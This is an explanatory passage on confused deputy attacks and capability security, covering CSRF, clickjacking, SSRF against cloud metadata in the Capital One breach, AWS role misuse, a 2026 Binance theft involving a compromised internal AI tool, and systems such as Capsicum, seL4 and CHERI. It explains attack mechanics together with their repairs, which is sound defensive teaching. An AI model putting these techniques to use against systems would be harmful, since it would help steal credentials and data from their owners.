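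Both sets of rules also guarantee that code changes only the locations it has authority to write. The loss of Tymshare's billing records would not have violated this guarantee, because the compiler had authority to write to BILL.

The attack through `output` succeeds under access control. It fails under the capability rules because the caller would need a write reference to BILL to put in `output`, and the system prevents the caller from obtaining one. Rajani and colleagues give this reasoning for a compiler without the statistics line, and it covers only references that the caller supplies.

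They then describe three attacks that the capability rules do not stop. In each, the deputy already has access to the reference it needs, and the attacker influences what it writes:

- The deputy copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location. Rajani and colleagues suggest this as a model of SQL injection, in which an attacker's text reaches a database through a web server that has the right to change it.
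- The deputy writes one of two fixed values, and a yes-or-no setting that the attacker controls determines which.
- A reference to a protected location is already in `output` when the program starts. The attacker leaves it there and supplies only the value.

Capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack under two restrictions. Privileged code may not contain a write reference to a protected location that interests the attacker unless the code is endorsed, and the starting memory may not contain such a reference at all. Rajani and colleagues concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Under them, Hardy's compiler would need an endorsement for the one line that uses its license.

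An alternative is to keep the access control rules and also track where values come from. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it, and refuses to write a value with a low-trust label to a protected location unless the code is endorsed. A simpler version tracks values only as the program reads and copies them. The full version also accounts for the conditions that decide which commands run.

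| What the attacker influences | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking of copied values | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which file the deputy writes | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| The value it writes | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Which of two fixed values it writes | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
| The value, with a reference already in place | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |

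Full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in the language, with no restrictions on the program or its starting memory, although endorsed code remains exempt. However, it is much less efficient than tracking copied values alone, and it stops two of the paper's five harmless example programs. The proofs cover a language with assignments, conditions and loops but no network, concurrent processes or revocation, so they are little evidence of how often each kind of attack occurs in practice. The limits on capabilities probably do apply to real systems, because checking every value against a policy is stricter than what most capability systems do, and a deputy in an ordinary capability system can just as easily copy a bad value into a file it is allowed to write.

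Whether all four attacks count as "confused deputy" attacks depends partly on the definition. In the 2026 discussion, Karp defines a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else, which excludes an attack that only changes the value. Stay had raised the same point in 2025 about Alice's word lists. Giving Bob capabilities for the right files would keep him away from the others, but it would not ensure that the words he sent her to write belonged there. Karp answered that he was concerned only with which file Alice wrote to. In 2003, Miller and colleagues likewise claimed only that a malicious party could not designate a forbidden resource if designation and authority were inseparable, and the first row of the table supports that claim. But a false entry may be as damaging to the owner of the billing records as an overwritten file, and capabilities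 alone do not prevent false entries.

Even the narrower claim depends on how programmers use capabilities. Karp asked whether anyone could prove that a confused deputy was impossible to express in a capability system. William Leslie replied that a confused deputy was possible, because a deputy could put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. If Tymshare's compiler had kept capabilities for STAT and BILL under those names and looked up whatever name a user typed, the original attack would still have worked.

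Miller answered that a deputy is safe from the attack if it uses only capabilities to designate resources, but he called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies would not meet. He expects most of those deputies to be safe anyway, though that argument cannot prove their safety.

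## Privilege escalation in browsers, clouds and signing services

Most programs on the web or in a cloud do not meet Miller's condition. They accept web addresses, account numbers and role names, which are plain text that anyone can write, and then act on this text with their own rights. An attack on such a program is easier to understand once we know who held the right, what attached it to the request, who chose the target, what the service failed to check, and which repair worked.

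### Cross-site request forgery

Suppose Carol, the shop's head accountant, has logged in to its payout page. The server has given her browser a *cookie*, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with later requests to the same site so that the server can recognise her. Carol then visits Bob's site in another tab. Bob's page contains a hidden form that would change the payout account to his own, and a script that submits the form to the shop. The browser sends the form with Carol's cookie, and the shop changes the account.

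Bob chose the action and the account number, but the request carried Carol's right to change the payout settings because her browser attached her cookie. The shop checked that the cookie was valid, but not whether the request came from one of its own pages. Rajani and colleagues list this attack, *cross-site request forgery*, as a common example of a confused deputy.

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on Bob's page from reading the shop's pages. But the web has always let one site link to another and submit forms to it, so the policy doesn't stop Bob's page from sending the request. Bob can't see the shop's reply, and he doesn't need to, because the shop has already made the change.

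The usual fix relies on Bob being unable to read the shop's pages. When the shop's server builds the payout form, it generates a long random token, stores a copy with Carol's session and puts the token in a hidden field. It rejects any form that comes back without the right token. A token with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to guess. The browser attaches cookies automatically but never adds the token to a form from another site, so the shop has in effect added some explicit authority to an ambient system.

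The server has to tie each token to one session. If the shop accepts any token it has issued, Bob can open his own account, collect a valid token and put it in the form that Carol's browser will submit. Tokens also fail if Bob can run his script inside one of the shop's own pages, where it can read the hidden field. Many sites use one token for a whole session, which shows that a request came from the site's own page but not that Carol wanted that particular change.

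A second repair changes when the browser sends the cookie. The server can give a cookie a `SameSite` setting with one of three values:

| Setting | Carol uses the shop's own page | Carol follows a link from Bob's page | Bob's page submits the payout form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cookie sent | cookie sent | cookie sent |
| Lax | cookie sent | cookie sent | no cookie |
| Strict | cookie sent | no cookie | no cookie |

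The table assumes the form uses POST, the web's usual method for requests that change something. In 2020 Chrome began treating cookies without a SameSite setting as Lax, which protected many sites without any work by their programmers. Lax still leaves a site exposed if an ordinary link can change its data. The setting also treats `help.shop.example` and `pay.shop.example` as one site, so an attacker who controls the first can forge requests to the second. Carol's rights are still ambient under this repair, but in fewer situations. Many sites use both repairs. The attack doesn't work against a site whose own script has to add a login token, such as an OAuth token, to each request.

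In *clickjacking*, Bob loads the shop's real page in an invisible frame and places it over a harmless-looking button on his own page. When Carol tries to click Bob's button, she clicks the shop's instead. Carol has the right to take that action and her browser attaches her cookie, but Bob chose what she clicked. The random token doesn't help, because the shop's own page sends the request and includes it. The shop can prevent this by sending a `frame-ancestors` instruction, which lists the sites allowed to show its page in a frame. Lax and Strict cookies help too, since the browser doesn't send them to a page that another site has framed.

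### Server-side request forgery and Capital One

Attackers can also misdirect servers. Rajani and colleagues' list of confused deputies includes the FTP bounce attack, in which a user told a file-transfer server to send its data to a third machine. The connection then came from the server's position in the network, which the third machine might have trusted. *Server-side request forgery* applies the same idea to web servers. Suppose the shop lets suppliers add a product photo by entering its web address, and the shop's server downloads the picture. If Bob enters an address inside the shop's private network, the server may fetch something he could not reach himself.

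On Amazon's cloud, AWS, one such address is the fixed internal address of the *metadata service*, which provides each rented machine with information about itself, including temporary keys for any role the machine's owner has assigned to it. In the original version of the service, a program on the machine could get these keys with a plain request for the right page.

The server is authorized to get the keys, and its network position attaches that authority to every request it sends, including one to an address Bob chose. The metadata service checks only that the request comes from the machine, so it cannot distinguish a program that needs the keys from one that is fetching a supplier's photo. The server therefore acts as Bob's confused deputy. If it then shows him what it downloaded, he can use the keys to take over the role from his own computer until they expire.

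The best-known case is the 2019 breach at Capital One, a large American bank. According to the criminal complaint against Paige Thompson, whom a jury convicted in 2022, a misconfigured firewall allowed outside commands to reach one of the bank's cloud servers. The first command obtained keys for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF usually stands for web application firewall). The second used the keys to list more than 700 of the bank's storage folders, and the third copied data from folders on that list. The technique is not named in the complaint, but Amazon told Senator Ron Wyden in August 2019 that it believed the attacker had used server-side request forgery. Amazon added that the role's permissions were probably broader than the bank had intended.

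Capital One estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The data included about 140,000 American Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The intruder got in on 22 and 23 March 2019, and the bank found out in July after an outsider emailed it. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined Capital One 80 million dollars for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved operations to the cloud.

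The bank's storage worked as configured, since the requests carried valid keys for a role that had permission to read the folders. The requests were unusual, however, because according to the complaint that role did not normally list folders.

In November 2019 Amazon introduced a second version of the metadata service, which works in three steps:

1. A program asks for a session token, using PUT, a method that ordinary downloads don't use, and states how long the token should last, up to six hours.
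2. The service returns the token. By default, the reply can't travel more than one step across the network, and the service refuses token requests that carry a header many proxies add when they forward traffic.
3. The program includes the token in a header with each later request for metadata.

In many cases of server-side request forgery, the attacker controls only the address. The photo downloader sends an ordinary GET request without special headers, so Bob can't use it to get a session token. An attacker who can choose the method and headers, or run commands on the machine, can still get one. The token shows only that the requester can send a kind of request that most misdirected servers can't. Any program on the machine can ask for a token, so having one doesn't show that the program is entitled to the role.

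The public record does not show whether the new version would have stopped the Capital One intruder, since that depends on how much of the request she controlled. A role with access to fewer folders would have reduced the loss either way. Amazon left the old version available so that existing software would keep working, but a machine that accepts both versions gets little protection, so owners had to turn the old one off. Amazon did not announce until 2023 that new types of machine, starting in mid-2024, would accept only the new version by default.

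### One vendor, many customers

Companies often let an outside vendor into their cloud accounts, for example to monitor costs. On AWS, the customer creates a role that can read its billing data and attaches a *trust policy*, which states who may use the role, in this case the vendor's AWS account. The customer gives the vendor the role's full name, which consists mainly of the customer's account number and a label. To produce a report, the vendor asks AWS for temporary keys to the role.

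Bob can exploit this arrangement by becoming a customer of the same vendor. He enters the name of the shop's role on the form where he should enter the name of his own. The name is not a secret, and if the vendor tells every customer to use the same label, Bob needs only the shop's account number to work it out. The vendor then asks AWS for keys to the shop's role, gets them and shows Bob the shop's billing data.

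Bob chose the role, but the vendor made the request under its own AWS identity, which had the right to use that role. AWS checked that the request came from the vendor, which was all the trust policy required. It did not check which customer the vendor was working for. Similarly, the operating system at Tymshare could identify the compiler as the program writing to the file, but not who had chosen the file.

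AWS's repair is an *external ID*. The vendor assigns a different ID to each customer, and the shop adds a condition to its trust policy that the request must include the shop's ID. Whenever the vendor asks for keys, it sends the ID of the customer it is serving:

| Customer the vendor is serving | Role named | ID the vendor sends | ID the role requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | the shop's | shop-17 | shop-17 | allowed |
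| Bob | Bob's | bob-42 | bob-42 | allowed |
| Bob | the shop's | bob-42 | shop-17 | refused |

Bob can change the role name but not the ID, because the vendor looks up the ID in its own records. If the vendor lets customers type in an ID, Bob can enter `shop-17` and bypass the protection. The shop also has to include the condition in its policy, so a careful vendor should test that a new customer's role rejects requests without the right ID.

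AWS doesn't treat the external ID as a secret, and anyone who can view the role's settings can read it. The random token in a web form has to be secret because Bob writes the forged request himself, but here the vendor writes the request, so knowing the shop's ID doesn't help Bob unless he can make the vendor send that ID. For the same reason, an external ID doesn't protect against a dishonest vendor or an attacker who has taken over the vendor's systems.

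Amazon's own services can end up in the vendor's position. Suppose the shop lets Amazon's logging service write to one of its storage folders. If the folder's policy names only the service, another customer may be able to have its own logs delivered there. AWS therefore lets the policy also require that the service be acting for a particular account or resource.

### The right to assign a role

Cloud services also run their customers' code, and that code needs rights of its own. Suppose Dan, a developer at the shop, is allowed to create small programs in its cloud account but not to read the payroll files. The account has a role called `payroll-export`, which can read them. If Dan can assign that role to a program he creates, he can have the program read the payroll files and send him the contents.

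The role held the right to the files, and the cloud service attached it to Dan's program by giving the program the role's keys. Dan chose both the role and the code. Every check succeeds: Dan may create programs, he may assign the role, and the role may read the files. But no check compares what Dan can obtain through the program with what he may read himself. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, his permissions don't include the payroll files, but his authority does. If Dan can run any code he likes under a role, then

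authority(Dan) ⊇ permissions(`payroll-export`).

AWS requires a separate permission, `iam:PassRole`, to assign a role to a service, and an administrator can restrict it to particular roles and services. The fix is to treat this permission as a grant of everything the role can do. Letting Dan assign any role in the account could make him an administrator, even if his other permissions look modest. Auditors can also miss the assignment because AWS doesn't log it as a separate event, so they have to look for it in the record of the program's creation.

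Restricting this permission is not enough if Dan can edit a program that already has the role. His new code will run with the role's rights, even though someone else assigned them. Unix has the same problem with any setuid program that the wrong people can modify. An administrator therefore has to check both who can assign rights and who can add or change code that runs with them.

### The Binance theft

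Attackers also used a permission to deploy code as one step in stealing assets worth about 6.34 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The attack was a takeover of employees' computers and credentials.

The company's account changed as it investigated. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, suggested that an engineer's compromised laptop had let the attacker reach a service container, which is a packaged program running in isolation from others. A longer set of initial findings followed on 3 November. As The Block (2026) summarises them, the attack had four stages:

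- In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the incident had exposed his role and his colleagues.
- In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment that contained malware.
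- On 20 October, the attackers used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices. On one they found a permission to deploy containers.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script that started the theft.

The owner of a wallet has to sign each cryptocurrency transfer with a private key. Binance used an internal service to produce these signatures, and said on 30 October that it had found no evidence of a leaked key. The attackers could steal the money without a key because they could get the service to sign. The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used* quotes the company as saying that they used the service "to initiate transactions outside the normal withdrawal process."

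The signing service thus had the right to move the money. The attackers used the stolen credentials and the new container to gain access to the service, and they chose where the money went. Binance's description suggests that the service signed without requiring a matching customer withdrawal, although it doesn't establish what other checks were in place. Two days after the theft, Sandeep Pyapali, the head of the company Mesta, similarly guessed in Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026) that the withdrawals could have looked genuine to the exchange's software if the attacker was using an employee's access.

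The signing service resembles a confused deputy because it used its own authority on targets that outsiders had chosen. But the fixes for the earlier cases would probably have done little here, because a random token or an external ID works when the attacker can't control the program that supplies it. Someone who has taken over an engineer's machine can usually read whatever that machine would send, or make it send the request.

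An owner who cancels a stolen credential also has to find and cancel every grant the thief made with it. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) reports that attackers moved about 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. They also abused an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program on the blockchain, and set up unauthorised delegations for Binance's wallets. Suspending withdrawals did not cancel the delegations, because they existed on the blockchain and not in Binance's withdrawal system. Binance divides control of its keys among several parties to guard against theft, so nobody could use a single key to cancel the delegations immediately. The company removed them at 00:10, about four hours after the XRP transfers.

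### What is known about the AI tool

The June incident and the October attack involved different AI tools. In June an engineer looking for a coding tool, which Binance has not named, got malware from a tampered installer. In October the attackers used a tool that belonged to Binance. Reports differ on what they gained from it. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) says they took control of two engineers' "wallets", while The Block and Mynavi News refer to the engineers' devices. The second version fits the sequence better, since the attackers still needed the deployment permission and nine more days before they took any money.

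Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques used in the attack, and says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Mynavi News reports that the initial findings do not show which of the tool's functions the attackers abused. The tool may have held broad credentials of its own, passed instructions between employees' machines or followed malicious text, and each would need a different fix. *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026), published by Điện tử và Ứng dụng, notes that the findings also do not establish that the AI carried out the unauthorised transfers itself. The theft is therefore evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder move from one machine to another, but it can't yet be counted as prompt injection or as an agent acting on its own.

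Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore and was not part of the investigation, considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the new element in the attack. He told the Jerusalem Post, as reported in UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, that other parts of the attack came from familiar problems that required no language model, including reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions. If he is right about the permissions, a narrower right to deploy containers might have stopped the attackers before they reached the signing service, regardless of what the AI tool did.

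Binance has also replaced the compromised devices, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected wallet system. These steps remove the access it knows the attackers had, but no independent evidence yet shows how well the new controls work. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported on 24 November that the company had hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security. In early December, Binance had still not said when the outside audits would finish, according to *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (Financial Watch, 2026).

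## Capabilities, or references that carry their own authority

The random token in a web form and the external ID in a cloud request both tie a request to the right party, but programmers have to add them to each service separately. Hardy preferred a more general fix, in which a program can refer to a file only through a capability, a reference that also carries the right to use the file. An attacker then can't name a file and rely on the deputy's right to use it.

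### The compiler without file names

In Hardy's capability version of the Tymshare case, the compiler starts with one capability, which refers to the statistics file and allows writing to it. The user who runs the compiler passes it another, for the file that should receive debugging output. In outline, the compiler does this:

```
compile(source, debug):
    write features(source) to stat
    write debugging_output(source) to debug
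```

`stat` and `debug` each work like a file descriptor: each is a protected reference to one file and contains no file name. The compiler never passes text such as `(SYSX)STAT` to the operating system, so the system just follows the reference, without looking up a name or searching a pool of rights.

Suppose a user wants to overwrite BILL. Typing `(SYSX)BILL` doesn't work, because the compiler requires a capability, not text. The user can pass only capabilities they hold, and neither they nor the compiler holds one for BILL. STAT is also safe, even though the compiler can write to it, because the user has no way to put the compiler's capability into `debug`.

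An accountant who holds a capability to write to BILL could still pass it to the compiler and lose the billing records, but the accountant could have overwritten them directly.

People will still want to type file names, so some program has to turn names into capabilities. Miller and Shapiro show why it matters which program does this, using two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
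cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

With the first command, the user's shell passes two file names to `cp`, which opens the files itself, so `cp` needs the right to open any file the user might name. With the second, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two descriptors. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them for this job. A capability system allows only the second arrangement.

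Before building capability systems, Hardy and his colleagues feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. He reports that the systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He also calls their performance excellent, but gives no measurements.

### How a program obtains a capability

The repair works only if the user can't get a capability for BILL, so a capability system needs strict rules about where capabilities come from. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2011) sets out these rules for *object-capability* systems, where each running component is an *object* with its own code and its own store of references. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold.

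Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol are now three such objects rather than people. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

| Way | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | Bob refers to Carol when the system starts | a decision by whoever set up the system |
| Creation | Bob creates Carol | nothing more; at first, only Bob refers to Carol |
| Endowment | Alice creates Bob with a reference to Carol | Alice already refers to Carol |
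| Introduction | Alice sends Bob a message containing a reference to Carol | Alice already refers to both Bob and Carol |

In E, a programming language that Miller uses for his examples, Alice introduces Bob to Carol by calling `bob.foo(carol)`. This sends Bob the message `foo` and a reference to Carol. Bob receives the reference itself, whatever name Alice's code uses for it.

These rules limit what any program can ever reach, which Miller sums up as "only connectivity begets connectivity." If each object is drawn as a point and each reference as an arrow, an introduction adds an arrow from Bob to Carol only if Alice already has arrows to both, so all three were already part of one connected network. Creation and endowment attach a new object to its creator's network. Since no rule joins two separate networks, a program with no chain of references connecting it to the payroll file can never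 gain access to it, whatever the program's code does.

The argument fails if programs can get references or influence one another in some other way. C++, for example, lets a program turn an arbitrary number into a memory address, so Bob could invent a reference to Carol. Java prevents that, but unrelated objects can still communicate through certain shared variables. An object-capability language has to prevent both invented references and this kind of communication.

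### Passing on a weaker right

A plain capability gives full and permanent access to whatever it refers to. If Alice wants to give Bob less access, she can derive a weaker right from her own, such as one that allows reading but not writing, and pass him that instead. This is called *attenuation*.

More elaborate limits need a small program between Bob and Carol that forwards only acceptable messages. Miller and Shapiro call this a filtering facet. They point out that Alice could build one even on Unix, as a process that reads Bob's requests from a socket and carries out the acceptable ones with her permissions.

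The online shop could implement its refund voucher in the same way:

```
make_voucher(payments, payment, limit):
    used = false
    refund(amount):
        if used or amount <= 0 or amount > limit: refuse
        used = true
        payments.refund(payment, amount)
    return refund
```

The ticket system holds `payments`, a capability for the whole payment service. When it assigns a ticket, it calls `make_voucher` with the customer's payment and a limit of 50 dollars, then gives the support program only the resulting `refund` function. A request for 400 dollars fails, and so does a second request on the same ticket. The program can't redirect the refund to a colleague's ticket because `refund` is tied to one payment and accepts only an amount.

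The voucher does what a cell marked "create" in the access matrix could not, but the protection depends on the voucher's code. If a programmer added a function that returned `payments`, the support program could refund anything. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) develops a logic for proving that code of this kind protects its private data from unknown programs. Most programmers will have to keep the code short enough to check by eye instead.

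### The equivalence dispute

Miller and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat access control lists and capabilities as equivalent, one that hides the main advantages of capabilities. Many textbooks present the two as ways of storing the same access matrix, lists by column and capabilities by row, which makes the choice between them look like a matter of convenience. They report that David Wagner, who co-wrote *Setuid Demystified*, believed the two were roughly equivalent until a member of their group persuaded him otherwise, and that he agreed to go on record saying so.

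They reply that the matrix shows a system at one moment and doesn't specify how the rights may change or which way the stored references point. An access control list is stored with the file and refers to principals, so programs need a separate set of names to refer to files. In a capability system, the program holds a capability that refers to the file and can also serve as the program's name for it.

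The owner of a file can usually edit its whole access control list, and so decides who else may use it. In a capability system, each program manages the rights it holds and passes them on to others. Capability systems can also give each new process its own small set of rights.

Miller and colleagues accept that some of these differences are matters of practice. Lampson suggested that a list could distinguish individual processes, and his original account of the matrix included rules for changing it, although most people later remembered only the table. But Miller and colleagues argue that an access control list can never combine designation with authority, because its references point from the resource to the subjects that may use it. The equivalence claim is therefore reasonable for a snapshot of who may do what, but not for how programs request access or pass it on.

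### Can capabilities be confined?

A second objection is that capabilities spread out of control, because any program that holds one can pass it on. Much of the later literature relied on an argument Boebert published in 1984. It concerns a system with two levels of secrecy, in which high-level programs may read low-level data but not write it, and low-level programs may write high-level data but not read it. These rules should stop secrets from reaching low-level programs.

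Suppose Alice is a low-level program, Bob is a high-level one, and each level has its own segment of memory. Boebert's attack works as follows:

1. Alice holds a capability to write to the low segment, as the rules allow.
2. Alice stores that capability in the low segment.
3. Bob reads the low segment and picks up the capability.
4. Bob uses it to copy secrets from the high segment to the low one, where Alice can read them.

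Miller and colleagues answer that step 2 requires a system in which programs can store capabilities anywhere they can store data. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data. Their designers can therefore let data pass between the levels in the permitted direction while blocking all capabilities, so Bob never receives the capability in step 3. Boebert's attack works in systems that represent capabilities as ordinary strings of bits, unless their designers add further protection.

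Object-capability systems also restrict who can give a capability to whom. Alice can introduce Bob to Carol only if Alice has a reference to Bob. This restriction is the basis of *confinement*, which means running an untrusted program so that it can't send its data or rights to anyone outside.

In Miller and Shapiro's example, a customer named Cassie wants to enter financial data into a calculator program written by Max, whom she doesn't trust. Max supplies the code in a *factory*, an object that contains code but no capabilities. Cassie starts the calculator from the factory and chooses every reference it receives. If none of them leads to Max, the calculator can't send him her data. If Max instead gave her access to a calculator that was already running, she couldn't tell what other references it held.

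Miller and Shapiro leave out *covert channels*, such as a program that signals secrets by varying how long it takes to respond. The protection covers only programs that the customer starts herself.

### Revocation by forwarder

The third objection is that nobody can take back a capability after giving it away. Miller and colleagues agree that this is true of the capability itself, but access through it can still be revocable. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder instead of a direct reference to Carol:

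```
Bob ───> F ───> R ───> Carol
                ^
                |
              Alice
```

Alice creates F and R, gives Bob access to F and keeps control of R. Messages that Bob sends to F pass through R to Carol. To end Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol. Bob still holds F, but messages he sends to it no longer reach Carol. If Bob has passed F to a fourth object, Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment.

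In 1974, David Redell described how to revoke capabilities by using forwarders, decades before some of the papers that called revocation infeasible. Forwarding adds steps to every message, but two capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduce this overhead by caching where a chain of forwarders leads.

Alice has to set up the forwarder before giving Bob access, because the forwarder can't cut off a direct reference Bob already has. As Miller and Shapiro note, their simple version also assumes that Carol never replies with a direct reference to herself. Revocation also can't erase data Bob has already copied.

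Miller and colleagues suspect that the objections about confinement and revocation persist because people think of capabilities as physical keys. Anyone with a key can copy it for anyone else, and no one can put a lock between one key and another. Both objections hold for a system that works this way. The confinement objection also holds for SPKI, a standard for signed certificates that name a resource and the access allowed to it, because anyone who holds such a certificate can give a copy to anybody. The revocation objection does not hold for SPKI, because a program could in principle act as a forwarder by accepting one certificate and using another, though Miller and colleagues had not heard of anyone doing this.

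### Selecting a right and naming a resource

Miller and colleagues use two properties to explain why some forms of explicit authority protect deputies better than others. *No Ambient Authority* means a program must select the right it uses for each access. *No Designation Without Authority* means naming a resource always conveys the right to use it.

The second property implies the first. Every request has to identify its target, so if the identifier includes the right, choosing the target also chooses the right. The first does not imply the second, because a program might select one of two payment keys and then separately give the number of the payment to refund. The program has selected its authority, but the payment number is plain text that could have come from anyone.

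| Way of making a request | Must the program select a right? | Does naming the resource convey the right? | Protection of deputies, according to Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a Unix file by name | no | no | danger |
| Presenting an SPKI certificate | yes | no | better |
| Using an open file descriptor | yes | yes | best |
| Using an object capability | yes | yes | best |

With only the first property, Hardy's compiler could keep one key for statistics and accept another from the user for debugging output, and it would be safe as long as it used each key for its own purpose. But the compiler would still receive the key and the file name separately, so a programmer could combine the wrong pair. If the two can't be separated, the programmer can't mismatch them. Each request also makes clear what the right is for, since the capability for the debugging file comes with the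 request to write debugging output.

### What existing systems enforce

Unix already lets one process send an open file descriptor to another through a local socket. The receiver can then use the file even if it lacks permission to open it by name. However, Miller and colleagues point out that an access control list governs the socket, so the system's ordinary permissions decide how descriptors spread. The receiver also keeps its ambient right to open other files by name. Several newer systems close one or both of these gaps, at different levels:

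| System | What a capability refers to | What enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | an open file, directory or connection | the FreeBSD kernel |
| seL4 | a piece of memory, a communication channel or another kernel object | the seL4 kernel |
| CHERI | a range of memory addresses | the processor |
| WASI | a file, directory or other service from the host | the WebAssembly runtime |

**Capsicum** is an extension of Unix that researchers at Cambridge and Google introduced in 2010. FreeBSD, a free Unix-like system, has included it by default since 2014. A program first opens the files it needs and then calls `cap_enter()`. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that rely on system-wide names, including ordinary calls to `open()`, and the process can't leave this mode. It can still use its descriptors, receive more from other processes, and open files below a directory for which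 it has a descriptor. It can also remove rights from a descriptor, such as the right to write.

"Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" reports that adapting the Chromium browser to use Capsicum took about 100 lines of code. The change was small because Chromium's developers had already split it into processes with different jobs. A program that opens files throughout its run needs more work, usually including a helper process that runs outside Capsicum's restricted mode. The main Linux kernel does not include Capsicum.

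**seL4** is a *microkernel*, a very small kernel that leaves most of an operating system's work to ordinary processes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. A process can derive a capability with the same or fewer rights and pass it to another process. The kernel can also invalidate capabilities directly, which cancels any delegation made with them without the need for a forwarder.

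Researchers have proved mathematically that seL4's C code matches its specification and that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. The original proof of the code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. It assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. According to Heiser, the proofs covered only single-core systems as of March 2026. He expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by mid-2026 and a proof of the version with strict limits on processor time in 2027.

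When software is divided into isolated components, they have to call each other through the kernel. seL4's *Performance*, a page of the project's own benchmarks from November 2026, reports that a call and its reply together took an average of 1,443 cycles on a 3.4 GHz Intel processor (about 0.4 microseconds) and 1,495 cycles on a 1.5 GHz RISC-V processor (about 1 microsecond). The calls themselves probably wouldn't slow most programs much, but these benchmarks don't measure complete applications. The project acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce.

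seL4 runs in electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO, starting with a model launched in 2024, and Heiser reports that it is also in use in national security systems. It is nevertheless hard to build on, because it comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Most successful deployments so far have involved its creators or companies that hired several graduates of their university. Newer systems built on top of it, including Heiser's own LionsOS, are meant to make this easier.

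**CHERI**, developed by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, applies the idea to individual pointers, the memory addresses programs use to find data. On a 64-bit machine, a CHERI pointer is 128 bits long and includes the limits of the memory it may reach and the operations it allows. The processor also keeps a hidden tag bit for each pointer. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and will not use the result as an address. A program can narrow a pointer's limits but not widen them.

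Arm began distributing Morello, a prototype board with a CHERI processor, in 2022. In a 2021 pilot study, Watson, Laurie and Richardson reported porting about six million lines of C and C++ desktop software to CHERI by changing 0.026 percent of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. That figure covers converting pointers; dividing the programs into components isolated from one another would take separate work. CHERI controls access to memory rather than files, so a program with safe pointers can still open `report.txt` by name if the operating system allows it.

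**WASI** is a set of interfaces for running WebAssembly programs outside a web browser. WebAssembly is a portable program format whose code can reach the operating system only through functions that the host supplies. To let a program use files, the host typically opens a directory and gives the program a handle to it. The program can open files below that directory, but the host refuses a path such as `../payroll` that would lead outside it. WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, extended handles to other resources, such as network connections. The protection depends on what the host grants, since a user who gives a program the root directory has given it every file that the host can reach.

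### Leaked references and hidden access

On a single machine, an attacker can't steal a capability by copying its bits, because the kernel or runtime won't accept the copy. The attacker has to take over a program that holds the capability or get that program to pass it on. References between machines are harder to protect because they have to be sent as data.

According to Miller, the E language represents a remote object by a long random number, a fingerprint of its host's public key, and hints about where to find the host. A machine that holds the reference checks the host's key before revealing the random number, so an impostor can't collect the number by posing as the host. But anyone who learns all three items can use the object. Users can also write them out as a web-style address to send by email or read over the phone. The security of the reference then depends on how carefully people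 handle that address.

If the machine that hosts Bob is dishonest, it can misuse every reference given to any object it hosts, but no others. Miller therefore advises treating all the objects on a distrusted machine as if they were working together. A forwarder helps because it lets Alice cut off a leaked reference without knowing who has it.

After a leak, an investigator will also want to know who could have reached the resource. In 1984 Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of every subject with permission to use it. Miller and Shapiro object that a forwarder makes this list misleading. If Bob reaches Carol through F and R, the list omits him, even though Alice used the forwarder to limit his access.

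Miller distinguishes several answers to the question of who has access. Applied to the support program and its refund voucher, four of them would be:

| What the investigator calculates | Result for the support program | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | no direct access to the payment service | easy to calculate, but misses the voucher |
| Eventual authority | whatever refunds it will be able to cause | exact, but generally impossible to calculate |
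| Bound based on connections alone | possibly any refund | easy and safe, but too pessimistic |
| Bound that includes known code | one refund of up to 50 dollars | safe and more precise, but someone must analyse the voucher |

The last three are related by

eventual authority ⊆ bound with known code ⊆ bound from connections alone.

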